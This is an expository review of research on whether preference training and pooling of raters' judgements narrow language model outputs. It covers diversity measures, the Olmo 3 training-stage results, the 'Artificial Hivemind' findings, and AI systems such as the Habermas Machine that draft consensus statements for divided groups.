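Raters can reveal a difference in taste only if the answers they compare differ on that point. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who writes that they are struggling with a loss (*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*). Some people would prefer a reply that draws on faith, and others a secular one. If a model offers the rater four secular replies, the rater's choice doesn't show whether they would have preferred a religious one.

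To find out how common this is, they surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 of 60 everyday requests, with four answers to each. One was the default reply from a Llama model. The other three were hand-picked so that two expressed opposite values and one was balanced. Most of the sets of answers covered two contrasts from research on world values: traditional versus secular-rational values, and an emphasis on economic and physical security versus self-expression.

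Participants' average positions clustered around the balanced midpoint, but many people in every country fell clearly to one side or the other. Some of that spread is due to chance, because each participant saw only about 14 requests on the two contrasts combined, so someone choosing at random would often land away from the midpoint. Twenty-one language models answered the same requests much more uniformly. In English, nearly all the models' average positions were secular and self-expressive, and they matched only 41% of participants' positions. This tendency was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some models leaned the other way in Hindi.

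These models are narrow, but they cluster on one side instead of near the balanced answers, where a compromise between the participants would have been. This counts against the idea that pooling always pulls models to the centre. However, the survey's participants aren't the people whose ratings trained the models, and a compromise among a more secular group of raters could look one-sided in a national sample.

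The sets of answers that raters see are also uniform. When Zhang, Milli and colleagues drew four answers independently from a model, on average only 15% of the sets contained a traditional answer and 30% contained one that stressed security. More randomness in the choice of words didn't reliably help. When they instead requested all four answers at once and told the model to represent diverse values, without naming any, the shares rose to 60% and 53%. They call this *negatively correlated sampling*, because including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely.

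A training experiment measured how the missing answers affect what models learn. It used prompts from PRISM, an existing preference dataset with demographically balanced raters, and three sets of candidate answers: independent draws from a single Llama model, PRISM's original answers from 21 models, and answers from the same Llama model when asked for diverse values. GPT-4o stood in for a rater who consistently favoured one value, such as tradition. It then compared answers from models trained on each set with those of the original model. For the fine-tuning methods, models trained on either of the first two sets won about half the comparisons, as they would by chance. With the deliberately varied answers, the win rate rose to about 70–90%.

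Because GPT-4o both supplied the ratings and judged the results, some of the winning margin may reflect its quirks. But these would affect all three datasets, so they can't easily explain the gap between them. The experiment also involved no disagreement, since each simulated rater followed a single value throughout. The preference was lost before any ratings could be combined, so no pooling rule could have recovered it. Typicality bias may make this worse over time if a model that already favours conventional answers writes the candidates for the next round of ratings.

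Zhang, Milli and colleagues used their sampling method to collect Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the same five countries. For each opening prompt, raters chose among three deliberately varied answers and one default answer. At least ten people rated the answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how opinions divide on a single prompt. The training experiment tested whether a model could learn one chosen value, but not whether training on varied answers makes a model's own answers more varied.

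### What happens when one answer has to win

Varied candidates don't help much if the developer keeps only one winner per prompt. Chua and colleagues' Hidden Consensus study shows how arbitrary that choice can be. Each of its Malaysian prompts had three answers, labelled A, B and C, and the most widely accepted answer won. The three had majority support on similar numbers of prompts (79 for A, 80 for B and 73 for C), but A won on 57, B on 36 and C on 14, which makes A look far more popular than C.

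Ties can account for the gap. They are common with only three raters per prompt, and Chua and colleagues allow for an arbitrary rule to break them. Suppose raters accepted each answer at random, at the overall rate for its label, and ties went to the answer listed first. A, B and C would then win about 58, 35 and 14 prompts, almost exactly the observed numbers. If so, keeping one winner would discard well-liked answers only because they came later in the list.

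Chua and colleagues didn't train a model on these judgements. They meant one of the three answers to agree with the prompt, one to disagree and one to take a balanced position, but the models that wrote the answers often didn't follow this plan. So the study can't show whether picking a single winner favours balanced answers over partisan ones.

### Training with and without the disagreement

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues trained models and varied how they handled disagreement among raters before training. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five answers to gender-related prompts on five qualities: toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness. This produced 27,375 ratings on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly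 agree". The answers came from a model without safety training so that some would be offensive.

About three people rated each of the 1,761 answers. Ratings of the same answer differed in 85% of cases, although this includes pairs of raters who chose neighbouring points on the scale. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did.

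In their main experiment on disagreement, Ali and colleagues prepared the toxicity ratings in five ways and used DPO to train seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on each version. GPT-4o-mini then scored the toxicity of the models' answers. The table shows the average change from the same models' scores before this training.

| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
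| Average rating for each answer, rounded | −0.229 |
| Majority rating | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Only answers on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than taking the majority's rating, and about six times as much as keeping only unanimous cases. Ali and colleagues conclude that developers should treat disagreement as useful information rather than noise.

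The versions differ in size, however. The full version has 5,475 toxicity ratings. Reducing each answer to one rating leaves at most 1,761, and requiring unanimity leaves roughly 15% of the answers, or fewer than 300. The weak result for unanimous cases may come largely from a lack of training data. Comparing the average with the majority is fairer, because both give one rating per answer. The average did much better than the majority, and nearly as well as keeping every rating.

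But averaging doesn't preserve disagreement. Ratings of 1, 3 and 5 have the same average as three ratings of 3, so a model trained on averages gets the same signal from a divisive answer as from a mediocre one. Averaging does give dissenters some influence. Ratings of 1, 1 and 5 average to about 2.3, whereas the majority rating is 1. The experiment therefore supports counting every rater's opinion and its strength, but provides little evidence on whether the spread of opinions also needs to be preserved.

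The rating scale, the training method and who the raters were also affected the results. Training on five-point ratings reduced toxicity by 0.242, compared with 0.198 when Ali and colleagues converted the same ratings to agree or disagree. When they trained for low toxicity and emotional awareness together, DPO reduced toxicity by 0.159 and GRPO by only 0.020. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's, and training on liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' raised emotional awareness by 0.049. A developer who trains one model on everyone's ratings won't see these differences between groups of raters, but they are smaller than the 0.084 gap between keeping every rating and taking the majority.

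None of these scores measure how varied or specific the answers were. Ali and colleagues generated the test answers at a temperature of zero, where a model always picks its most probable next token and so gives one answer per prompt. They scored these answers for toxicity and emotional awareness. A model that answered every offensive prompt with the same polite sentence would have done very well on the toxicity score. Keeping the disagreement made the models less toxic, but these results don't show whether it made their answers more or less varied.

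## How much variety models lose in training, and at which stage

If combining preferences makes models narrow, much of the narrowing should happen when developers train them on preferences. Researchers can check this by saving a copy of the model after each training stage, giving each copy the same prompts many times, and comparing how much the answers vary. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) found that a model's summaries of the same post varied much less in wording and meaning after RLHF on people's comparisons of summaries than after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) alone. The summaries contradicted one another about as often as they did after SFT alone, and a larger KL penalty reduced variety further. Work from 2026 also covers the step from the base model to SFT, where some of the largest losses occur.

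### What the measures can detect

Researchers usually collect several answers to one prompt and compare them in pairs. For *embedding distance*, a separate model turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its content, and the score is one minus the average cosine similarity of the pairs. The score is 0 if all the answers have the same content and close to 1 if they have nothing in common.

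The *Vendi score* turns the same similarities into an effective number of answers:

Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

Here the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the matrix of similarities, divided by the number of answers. Sixteen identical answers score 1 and sixteen unrelated ones score 16. But answers that express different ideas in response to the same prompt don't count as unrelated. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the similarity between such answers is typically 0.70 to 0.72. If half of a model's answers express one idea and half express another, with a similarity of 0.7 between the halves, the eigenvalues are 0.85 and 0.15 and the score is only 1.5, so a score below 2 doesn't mean that all the answers express the same idea.

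*Logical diversity* is calculated using a classifier that estimates how likely one sentence is to follow from another and how likely it is to contradict it. The score is one minus the average amount by which the first probability exceeds the second. It is near 0 when the answers imply one another, near 1 when they are logically unrelated, and above 1 when they contradict one another more than they imply one another.

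All three scores measure narrowness. Logical diversity comes closest to measuring variety of opinion. A model that argues for school vouchers half the time and against them the other half should score high on logical diversity, but its answers may have a low embedding distance because they are all about vouchers. Neither entropy nor any of these scores detects generic writing or a shift toward middle positions.

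### Two training lines from one base model

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) tracked variety through the training of Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes the version from each stage. They tested 13 versions, each with 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks that included summaries, code, mathematics, stories and value-laden questions. They collected 16 answers per prompt from each version, usually for 500 prompts per task.

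The versions belong to three lines with the same base model: Think, Instruct and RL-Zero. Think models write out their reasoning before they answer, and Instruct models answer directly. Both went through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check. The six RL-Zero models skipped SFT and DPO. The table shows the average change in embedding distance at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's distance.

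| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Nearly all of the Think line's loss of variety happened before preference training. Its SFT data consisted of about 2.3 million worked answers from two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. A model that learns to imitate two similar models will give a narrow range of answers, even if no one has rated its answers.

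The −38 for Instruct reflects two rounds of SFT, because this line started from the Think model, which had already been through SFT. The second round raised variety from 38% of the base level to 62%. Karouzos and colleagues credit the new examples, which came from a wider range of sources. That is plausible, but the second round also removed the written reasoning, so it doesn't isolate the effect of having more sources.

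DPO then removed 23 points from the Instruct line, or 37% of its remaining variety, but only about a tenth of what remained in the Think line. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that the Think model was already so narrow that DPO had little to remove. These figures are averages, and the effect varied widely between tasks. In the Instruct line, DPO cut variety by 63 points on predicting the output of code but raised it by 21 points on school mathematics. Reinforcement learning then removed 37 points on school mathematics.

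The RL-Zero result shows that reinforcement learning doesn't always cause a large loss of variety, but the RL-Zero models also improved less. They solved 50% to 61% of the school mathematics problems at the first attempt, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct, and an AI judge preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time. The RL-Zero result is also an average over models and tasks. On Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions, three of the six RL-Zero models lost between 44% and 51% of the base model's variety.

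### Where the preference pairs came from

The 23-point fall under DPO did not come from training on people's preferences, though it looks like the best evidence here that preference training narrows a model. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the developers built one set of Instruct pairs by matching a preferred answer from a large model, Qwen3 32B, with a rejected answer from a very small one, Qwen3 0.6B. They assumed the larger model's answer was better, and nobody compared the two. They added pairs judged by a GPT model, and longer conversations in which a stronger and a weaker model each wrote a final turn. They built the Think pairs in a similar way to the first set.

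This loss of variety therefore happened without pooling human raters' preferences. In the first set, the larger model's answer always wins, so the data contain no disagreement for training to average away or turn into near-unanimity. The pairs teach the model to write more like one large model, which is enough to narrow the range of its outputs.

People's preferences may still have had an indirect effect. The Qwen and GPT models had probably learned from human ratings, and a model that imitates them could inherit any narrowing those ratings caused. The same applies to the SFT data. Measurements on Olmo 3 can't show how much of its narrowness came from its teachers' training.

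### Value-laden prompts

Combining preferences should matter most where people disagree about values. Karouzos and colleagues tested this with 500 prompts from PRISM, the dataset with demographically balanced raters.

| Version | Embedding distance | Vendi score | Logical diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.408 | 4.6 | 1.09 |
| Think, after SFT | 0.100 | 1.7 | 1.04 |
| Think, after DPO | 0.089 | 1.6 | 1.07 |
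| Think, final | 0.091 | 1.6 | 1.04 |
| Instruct, after SFT | 0.141 | 2.0 | 0.93 |
| Instruct, after DPO | 0.096 | 1.7 | 0.97 |
| Instruct, final | 0.090 | 1.6 | 0.95 |

Both lines kept only 22% of the base model's embedding distance, far less than their averages over all tasks. SFT accounted for most of the loss in both lines, including Instruct, where it removed 65 points and DPO removed 11. Logical diversity also fell during SFT, but it rose slightly during DPO in both lines. It should have fallen during DPO if preference training had removed one side of each argument.

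Karouzos and colleagues read the Instruct line's fall below 1 as a sign that its answers had become more uniform in stance as well as form. That is a lot to infer from a drop from 1.09 to 0.95, when 1 means that implications and contradictions balance. The classifier also compares answers by matching their sentences in order, so it can register a conflict over a minor detail. The researchers acknowledge that they can't tell whether the contradictions in the Think line's answers reflect several viewpoints or incoherence.

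Wording became more varied as content became less varied. On a scale from 0 to 1, the variety of word sequences in answers to PRISM prompts rose from 0.24 in the base model to 0.74 in Think and 0.70 in Instruct. Like the evasive voucher model, the trained models expressed similar content in many different ways. Part of the rise may be due to reduced repetition, since base models often repeat themselves, which lowers this score.

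The Think models' written reasoning doesn't explain the narrowing on these prompts. When Karouzos and colleagues made the final Think model answer without reasoning first, the embedding distance on PRISM rose only from 0.091 to 0.102. For summaries of Reddit posts the distance doubled, from 0.161 to 0.323, which contradicts their conclusion that no task recovered its variety this way. But the share of summaries that an AI judge preferred to a reference summary fell from 38% to 13%, so the extra variety may well have consisted of bad summaries.

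### Lost variety and removed mistakes

A base model's answers vary partly because many of them are wrong. For six tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues measured embedding distance among all answers and among correct answers only. The last column below shows the fall in distance from the base model to the final Instruct model among correct answers, divided by the fall among all answers.

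| Task | All answers | Correct answers only | Share of loss that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions with format rules | 0.349 → 0.154 | 0.333 → 0.155 | 91% |
| Algebra | 0.146 → 0.057 | 0.119 → 0.057 | 70% |
| School mathematics | 0.172 → 0.078 | 0.135 → 0.074 | 65% |
| Simple Python problems (MBPP) | 0.291 → 0.069 | 0.196 → 0.058 | 62% |
| Geometry | 0.198 → 0.101 | 0.145 → 0.087 | 60% |
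| Python functions (HumanEval) | 0.411 → 0.093 | 0.123 → 0.091 | 10% |

Removing wrong answers thus explains about 90% of the loss on HumanEval, 30% to 40% on mathematics and MBPP, and less than 10% on instructions with format rules. The paper's text gives somewhat lower figures for the share left unexplained. The difference is largest on MBPP, where the text gives 38% but the paper's averages imply 62%. The comparison is slightly uneven because it needs at least two correct answers per prompt. The base model rarely produces two on hard problems, so its figures come mostly from easier ones.

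No such check exists for the PRISM prompts, which have no correct answers. An AI judge preferred the final Instruct model's answers to the base model's 91% of the time, and it preferred the Think model's answers to the base model's 94% of the time, so some of the lost variety was probably in poor answers. But these preferences don't show how many good answers disappeared.

In *Sampling More, Getting Less*, Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) build the distinction into their measure by dividing the effective number of *valid* answers a model gives by the number of valid answers that exist. If a question has ten valid answers, and a model gives one of them 91% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time, the effective number is about 1.6, so the model covers 16% of the possible range.

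They tested 14 models and traced low coverage to two properties of the next-word probabilities. A few valid words get most of the probability, and the other valid words are mixed in with invalid ones further down the ranking. Raising the temperature therefore brings in invalid answers along with the missing valid ones. In one of their examples, GPT-5.5 repeatedly named Valparaíso, Chile, when asked for a random city. That answer seems unlikely to be a compromise between raters, since very few of them probably had strong views about Valparaíso.

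### The hivemind and the river

*Artificial Hivemind* measured how similar finished models' answers are, both within one model and between models. For 79% of model-prompt pairs, the model's 50 answers to the prompt had an average similarity above 0.8. Average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote exactly the same motto for a page about success and wealth.

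The best-known example is the request for a metaphor about time. *Artificial Hivemind*, by Jiang and colleagues, originally reported that the answers formed two clusters, one around "time is a river" and one around "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues reject the second cluster. In their own sample of answers, the river appeared in 80.5% and weaving in only 13.6%. They also labelled 2,150 answers that Jiang and colleagues had collected from 43 models, and found the river in 90.2%, a thief in 4.5% and weaving in 3.3%. Jiang and colleagues had identified the two clusters from a two-dimensional plot, but in Schaeffer and colleagues' data such plots captured only 25% to 41% of the variation. The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* describes two prominent regions in the plot.

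The correction makes the time metaphors look more concentrated, because it leaves one dominant idea and many rare ones. But time was also an unusually favourable example for finding little variety, since it produced the least varied answers within each model among the twelve subjects that Schaeffer and colleagues tried, which included love, food and the internet.

The wider claim about similarity holds in a weaker form. Jiang and colleagues reported a similarity above 0.8 for 61% of ordinary same-prompt pairs, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20% to 32% of same-prompt pairs with different ideas were that similar. The shared prompt therefore doesn't explain the difference of about 30 to 40 percentage points, which is what remains of the hivemind effect.

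Nobody knows how people would score on the same prompts. The river is one of the oldest metaphors for time, so a model that had learned human habits perfectly might use it very often. Schaeffer and colleagues collected answers in a small pilot meant for people, but didn't use them because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

The similarity between models is weak evidence about whether pooling preferences is responsible. Companies use different raters, so a quirk of one company's pool can't explain why so many models choose the river metaphor. But each pool could produce it separately if averaging removed individual favourites and kept a metaphor that most raters mildly liked. Similar training text, or training on one another's outputs, would have the same effect. Neither study compares the models with their own earlier versions, which would help to separate these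 explanations.

### Too uniform or too varied

Two other studies do compare models' answers with people's. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* measures variety by the chance that two independent answers to the same question match. The model's chance divided by the human chance is 1 if the model is as varied as people, and 2 if it has half as many effective choices as people.

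On questions from three large opinion surveys, three of four small chat models had typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, while the fourth was close to 1. When the same four models wrote programs, the ratios comparing the structure of their code with that of human solutions ranged from 0.74 to 1.64. Both Gemma models were too uniform and both Qwen models were too varied. A trained model can therefore score high for variety, though a high score isn't always desirable.

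The researchers then fine-tuned the models on people's own answers. After about 3,000 examples, every model's typical ratio was within 10% of the human level on all three surveys. But with very few examples, the model whose ratio had started near 1 became much narrower, and its ratio on one survey rose to 2.2. Limited data can narrow a model even without systematic bias. Suppose people split evenly on a question, and one training run produces a model that answers 70–30 and another produces one that answers 30–70. The two models average to an even split, but two answers from either model match 58% of the time, compared with 50% for people.

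The survey result shows that combining many people's *answers* doesn't have to reduce variety. SFT raises the average log-probability of the training answers, which amounts to minimizing Σ wᵢ KL(Pᵢ‖P). The linear pool minimizes the same quantity, so with enough examples the model reproduces the mixture of opinions in its data. The Think line's SFT used the same objective but mixed only two teachers.

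Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, address a weakness that all these measures share. A varied set of answers could come from people with settled but different views, or from people who are all equally unsure. To tell these apart, the paper uses an experiment in which people chose a colour for each of 199 words, twice. One person's two choices for a word should differ less than two people's choices if people have their own stable associations, but just as much if everyone has the same uncertain ones. The gap between variation across people and variation within one person averaged 15.8 for the human participants.

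The researchers simulated 150 participants with each model, either by raising the temperature or by adding text to the prompt, such as a description of a person. No model reached the human figure. Models with preference training scored about 0.5 lower than models without it. This difference was statistically clear but small compared with 15.8, and it reversed for the Gemma models at higher temperatures. In a second task, simulated participants judged which animals or politicians were more alike. People's concepts of politicians varied more than their concepts of animals, but the models mostly did not show this difference. Preference training lowered by 0.08 the estimated probability that a simulated group held more than one concept of a word.

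Most of this evidence again involves AI feedback, since four of the five preference-trained models learned from synthetic judgements. The fifth, Llama-Chat, learned from human ratings, but Murthy and colleagues had to exclude the version without preference training from both tasks because it gave too many invalid answers. So none of their usable before-and-after pairs tests training on human ratings.

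### The share that combining preferences can explain

In Olmo 3's Instruct line, DPO accounts for 23 of the 66 points of variety lost, or about a third. On the value-laden prompts it accounts for 11 of 78 points, or about a seventh, and in the Think line it accounts for much less. Even if people had supplied the comparisons, these shares would be upper limits on the effect of combining preferences. Models supplied them, so none of the loss can be attributed directly to pooling human raters' preferences, though some may have come from it indirectly, through the models that served as teachers and judges.

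Pooling preferences is a more plausible cause of lost variety in Kirk and colleagues' experiment, because its reward model learned from about 64,000 comparisons by human annotators. But the reward model alone doesn't seem to have caused all of the loss. When Kirk and colleagues used it only to pick the best of 16 summaries from the SFT model, the chosen summaries of different posts were at least as varied in wording and meaning as ordinary SFT summaries. Variety fell when reinforcement learning pushed the model towards high rewards. Picking the best of 16 is weak selection, so stronger selection might have reduced variety too. The annotators also followed a list of quality criteria, which left less room for differences in taste. Kirk and colleagues didn't train a model on one annotator's comparisons, so combining annotators' preferences could account for anywhere from none to most of the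 loss.

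## AI systems that write statements for divided groups

Readers can detect empty text or a shift to the middle, which entropy and embedding distance can't measure. Some AI systems draft a single statement for a group of people who disagree, and the members then report whether they agree with it and how good it is. Combining preferences should be most likely to produce platitudes in these systems, because the goal is a text that everybody accepts.

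### From written opinions to one statement

Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, built an early system of this kind for questions about British politics, such as whether to lower speed limits. It works in five steps:

1. Four or five people each write a short opinion.
2. A language model reads the opinions and drafts 16 candidate statements.
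3. A reward model reads one person's opinion alongside each draft and predicts how strongly that person would agree.
4. A formula combines the predictions into one score per draft, and the system returns the draft with the highest score.
5. The participants rate the statement for agreement and for quality, and the developers use these ratings to improve both models.

An ordinary reward model gives each answer one score for everybody. This one keeps each person's predicted approval separate until the fourth step, so the developers have to choose openly how to combine the predictions. They used generalized means, a family of rules from welfare economics that Chan and colleagues also applied to policies. The rules range from the average predicted approval, through the geometric mean, to the predicted approval of the least satisfied person.

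The choice of rule can decide whether a compromise wins. Suppose two equal voucher camps rate their favourite answer 1, the opposite answer 0 and the income limit 0.1. Under the average, each extreme scores 0.5 and beats the income limit, which scores 0.1. The income limit wins under the geometric mean or the minimum, because each extreme then scores 0. In the experiments, however, the choice of rule made no reliable difference to the average rating or the lowest one. This is probably because all 16 drafts came from a model trained to write consensus statements, so few would have been as far apart as the two extremes.

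Group members started on opposite sides of about half of the questions. In 40.8% of those rounds, every member at least somewhat agreed with one of the system's statements. To test whether people just liked well-written generalities, Bakker and colleagues secretly left one or two members' opinions out of some drafts. On a seven-point scale, the excluded members agreed with the statements 0.47 points less than the others did, but rated the statements' quality about the same. Platitudes should have pleased included and excluded members equally, so the statements had some content specific to the group. But half a point is a modest difference, and much of the approval may not have depended on whether the system had read a person's opinion.

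In a randomly chosen example, one participant wanted lower speed limits, another wanted them only in some places, such as built-up areas, and a third thought the limits were mainly fine. The AI-written statement described current limits as appropriate and called for stricter enforcement near places like schools and more education about the effects of speeding. It made real proposals, including the education, which none of the three had suggested, but dropped the lower limits that two of them had asked for. The statement was therefore neither empty nor a midpoint between their positions.

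### The Habermas Machine

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues developed this design into the Habermas Machine in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). They named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would agree. Their experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom.

The new system turns each person's predicted approval into a ranking of the drafts and holds a simulated election under the Schulze method, which always picks a draft that would beat every other in one-on-one majority votes, if there is one. Participants rank several of the winning drafts, criticize the top one in writing, and then rank revised statements. The voting rule itself does not favour compromise, since three predicted votes out of five are enough to win. Any pull toward the middle must come from the drafts,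 the criticism or the participants' own preferences.

Tessler and colleagues compared the machine with people by forming 75 groups of six and making one member of each the mediator. The mediators were trained and could earn a bonus, but they weren't professionals, and neither they nor the machine got a round of criticism. Participants preferred the machine's statements 56% of the time. Its statements were longer, averaging about 126 words compared with the mediators' 105, but participants endorsed them more strongly even after an adjustment for length.

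A separate panel of 155 people found the machine's statements clearer and more informative than other attempts at consensus. This is evidence against the charge that they were generic, though the extra words may have helped. The panel's ratings don't compare the statements with the participants' original opinions. Those averaged 65 words each, so a group of five wrote about 325 words, and the statements had to leave out some detail. The paper's opening summary also reports higher ratings for fairness, but its detailed results are more mixed. The panel thought the machine's statements captured the majority view better, but saw no difference in whether the statements summarized the opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

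Participants also changed their minds. Before and after the discussions, they gave their views on specific propositions, such as lowering the voting age to 16. Group agreement rose by about eight points on a scale from 0 (an even split) to 100 (everyone on the same side). In one experiment, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. People who only read one another's opinions showed no such change. Human mediators seemed to produce a similar shift when their statements won, so the shift may be due more to mediation than to the use of AI. But a statement that avoided the question would have given people little reason to change their views.

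Participants' views did not always move towards an even split. In an online assembly of 200 people chosen to represent the UK population, support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, while views on Brexit stayed the same.

Tessler and colleagues then measured where the statements stood between the camps. They converted each text into an embedding and found its position on a line from "disagree" to "agree". On this measure, 96% of the group statements fell within the range of the members' opinions. Dissenters made up 29% of members on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements. After the round of criticism, the weight rose to 0.36. In a group split four to one, the first statement would therefore tend to be much closer to the majority than to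 the dissenter, and criticism would move it somewhat toward the dissenter.

This measure can't distinguish a compromise from an evasion, because a text that takes no side would probably also fall between the two ends of the line. Individual statements are more revealing. *habermas machine*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong, describes a session on compulsory voting from the study's supplementary materials. The winning statement largely opposed compulsion but proposed that the government invest in other ways to raise turnout, an idea no participant had suggested. One of the five participants still disagreed with the rest at the end.

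### Does approval reward vagueness?

Supporters and opponents of school vouchers would both find little to object to in the statement that every child deserves a good school. A system that searches for the text with the fewest objections might be expected to find this kind of sentence, and could become more likely to do so as it searches more drafts. If one draft in a hundred is a platitude everybody would accept, a batch of 16 has a 15% chance of containing one, and a batch of 300 has a 95% chance.

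In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), some of the Habermas Machine's designers accept that seeking endorsement from large groups might produce "short, bland statements that say little of substance". They reply that the statements were informative in small groups, and that a system can also report where a group agrees and where it still disagrees. For a thousand people, they suggest finding common ground first within 100 tables of ten, then among the ten tables in each of ten clusters, and finally among the clusters. Participants could inspect the text at every level, but a specific proposal would have to survive three rounds of merging. The designers say the idea still needs testing.

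The effect of group size depends on the rule for choosing a statement. If each person independently has a 90% chance of accepting a proposal, five people will all accept it 59% of the time, while a hundred people almost never will. A system that requires everyone's approval would therefore have to choose safer statements as the group grew. Using majority rankings would avoid this, but the resulting statements could leave many members unhappy.

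Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, tested whether vague statements really do win more approval. They define ambiguity by asking a varied set of raters whether a policy permits or prohibits particular cases. If x is the average judgement that the policy permits a case, from 0 to 1, the policy's score for that case is

4x(1 − x)

and its overall score is the average across cases. Take a family earning $55,000 and a policy of giving vouchers to "families who need them". If half the raters think the family qualifies, the score for that case is 1. If the policy sets a limit of $40,000, everyone should agree that the family doesn't qualify, and the score is 0.

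The researchers expected ambiguity to help people agree by postponing their disputes. They first looked at four discussions on Pol.is, a platform where people post short statements and vote on one another's. More ambiguous statements did not consistently get more support from whichever of two opinion groups favoured them less. The researchers then looked at statements the Habermas Machine wrote for groups whose members had started on opposite sides. As ambiguity increased, fewer participants strongly agreed and more slightly agreed or were neutral, while the share who disagreed hardly changed.

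Vague statements thus won over few opponents and made supporters less enthusiastic. This is the best evidence so far against the claim that approval rewards vagueness, but it also suggests that vagueness hardly lowers scores on some approval measures. If a system counts only whether people agree, it treats slight and strong agreement alike, so its score would drop only for supporters who became neutral. A system that uses ratings or rankings is more likely to favour the clearer text.

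The evidence is limited because both analyses used language models as raters, and the models' ambiguity scores correlated at only 0.48 with scores from real people on 20 policies about campus speech. The analysis also didn't account for statement length. And a statement can be clear without being useful, as when everyone agrees on what a trivial proposal would require.

Three of the researchers behind this test had earlier worked on a project that shows how little can be learned from approval rates. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) describes the project, which brought together more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders in 2024. Participants wrote statements and voted on one another's, and an algorithm picked those with support across the groups. A language model condensed these into shorter statements, local experts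 reviewed them, and the participants voted again. The table shows the five demands addressed to world leaders. Its middle column gives the lowest agreement rate among three groups: Jewish Israelis, Palestinians with Israeli citizenship, and Palestinians from Gaza or the West Bank. The ranking score gives a demand 1 point for each first place, half a point for each second place, a third for each third place and so on, averaged across the groups.

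| Demand | Lowest agreement | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate ceasefire and release of all hostages | 92% | 0.88 |
| International fund to build foundations for a solution | 93% | 0.33 |
| Global coalition to help rebuild Gaza | 93% | 0.31 |
| Civil society included in peacebuilding discussions | 94% | 0.29 |
| Recognition of both sides' trauma | 90% | 0.27 |

The ceasefire was by far the participants' highest priority, yet its agreement rate was almost the same as that of the other demands. A system that returned only the statement with the highest minimum agreement would have chosen the demand to include civil society. The participants were peacebuilders who had volunteered, so their agreement doesn't show that Israelis and Palestinians in general would accept any of these demands. Konya and colleagues warn that methods based only on agreement may favour "anodyne statements",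 and call for automatic measures of concreteness to use alongside them.

*Agora* (2026), a tool for teaching people to find consensus, scores quality separately from support. Its scoring guide gives "the wage should be fair" as an example of a statement that may be popular but deserves a low quality score. But *Agora* uses a language model to rate clarity and specificity, and such ratings can be misleading. Dong and colleagues wrote 20 policies so that the decisive-sounding ones would cause disagreement and the vaguer-sounding ones wouldn't. When AI judges rated the text directly, their ranking was nearly the reverse of the intended one.

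Other critics object to a machine writing the consensus at all. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) argues that AI should discover agreement among positions that people have written, because a system that generates the agreement may replace their deliberation. People would then still do the reasoning, but the result wouldn't necessarily be more specific. The peacebuilders wrote the original statements, and the warning about anodyne results applies to the method that selected them. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports the critic Volpe's more basic objection that Habermas himself did not make consensus the goal of deliberation.

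### Several statements instead of one

A system can also write several statements instead of seeking a single text acceptable to everyone. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) proposes a short list of statements that represents different views in proportion to their support. To write five statements for 100 people, the ideal procedure first chooses a statement and a group of 20 people so that the lowest rating anyone in the group would give the statement is as high as possible. It adds that statement to the list, sets those 20 people aside and repeats the search among the rest.

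The number of statements on the list determines how much compromise is needed. With one statement and two equal voucher camps, the procedure picks the income limit, even if both camps rate it only slightly above the option they oppose. With two statements, each camp gets its favourite and the income limit is left out. If 65 people support vouchers for every family and 35 want none, the first of two statements represents 50 of the supporters. The second has to represent the other 15 supporters and all 35 opponents, so it proposes the income limit. A minority can still get a compromise if it is too small to get its own statement.

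In a trial on abortion policy, Fish and colleagues used a language model in place of the ideal procedure to produce five statements from the survey answers of 100 US residents. They then matched the statements to equal-sized groups within a new sample of 100 people. In this sample, 84 people said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one chose a rating below "well". This result shows how well people felt represented by the statement matched to them, not whether they could accept the other four.

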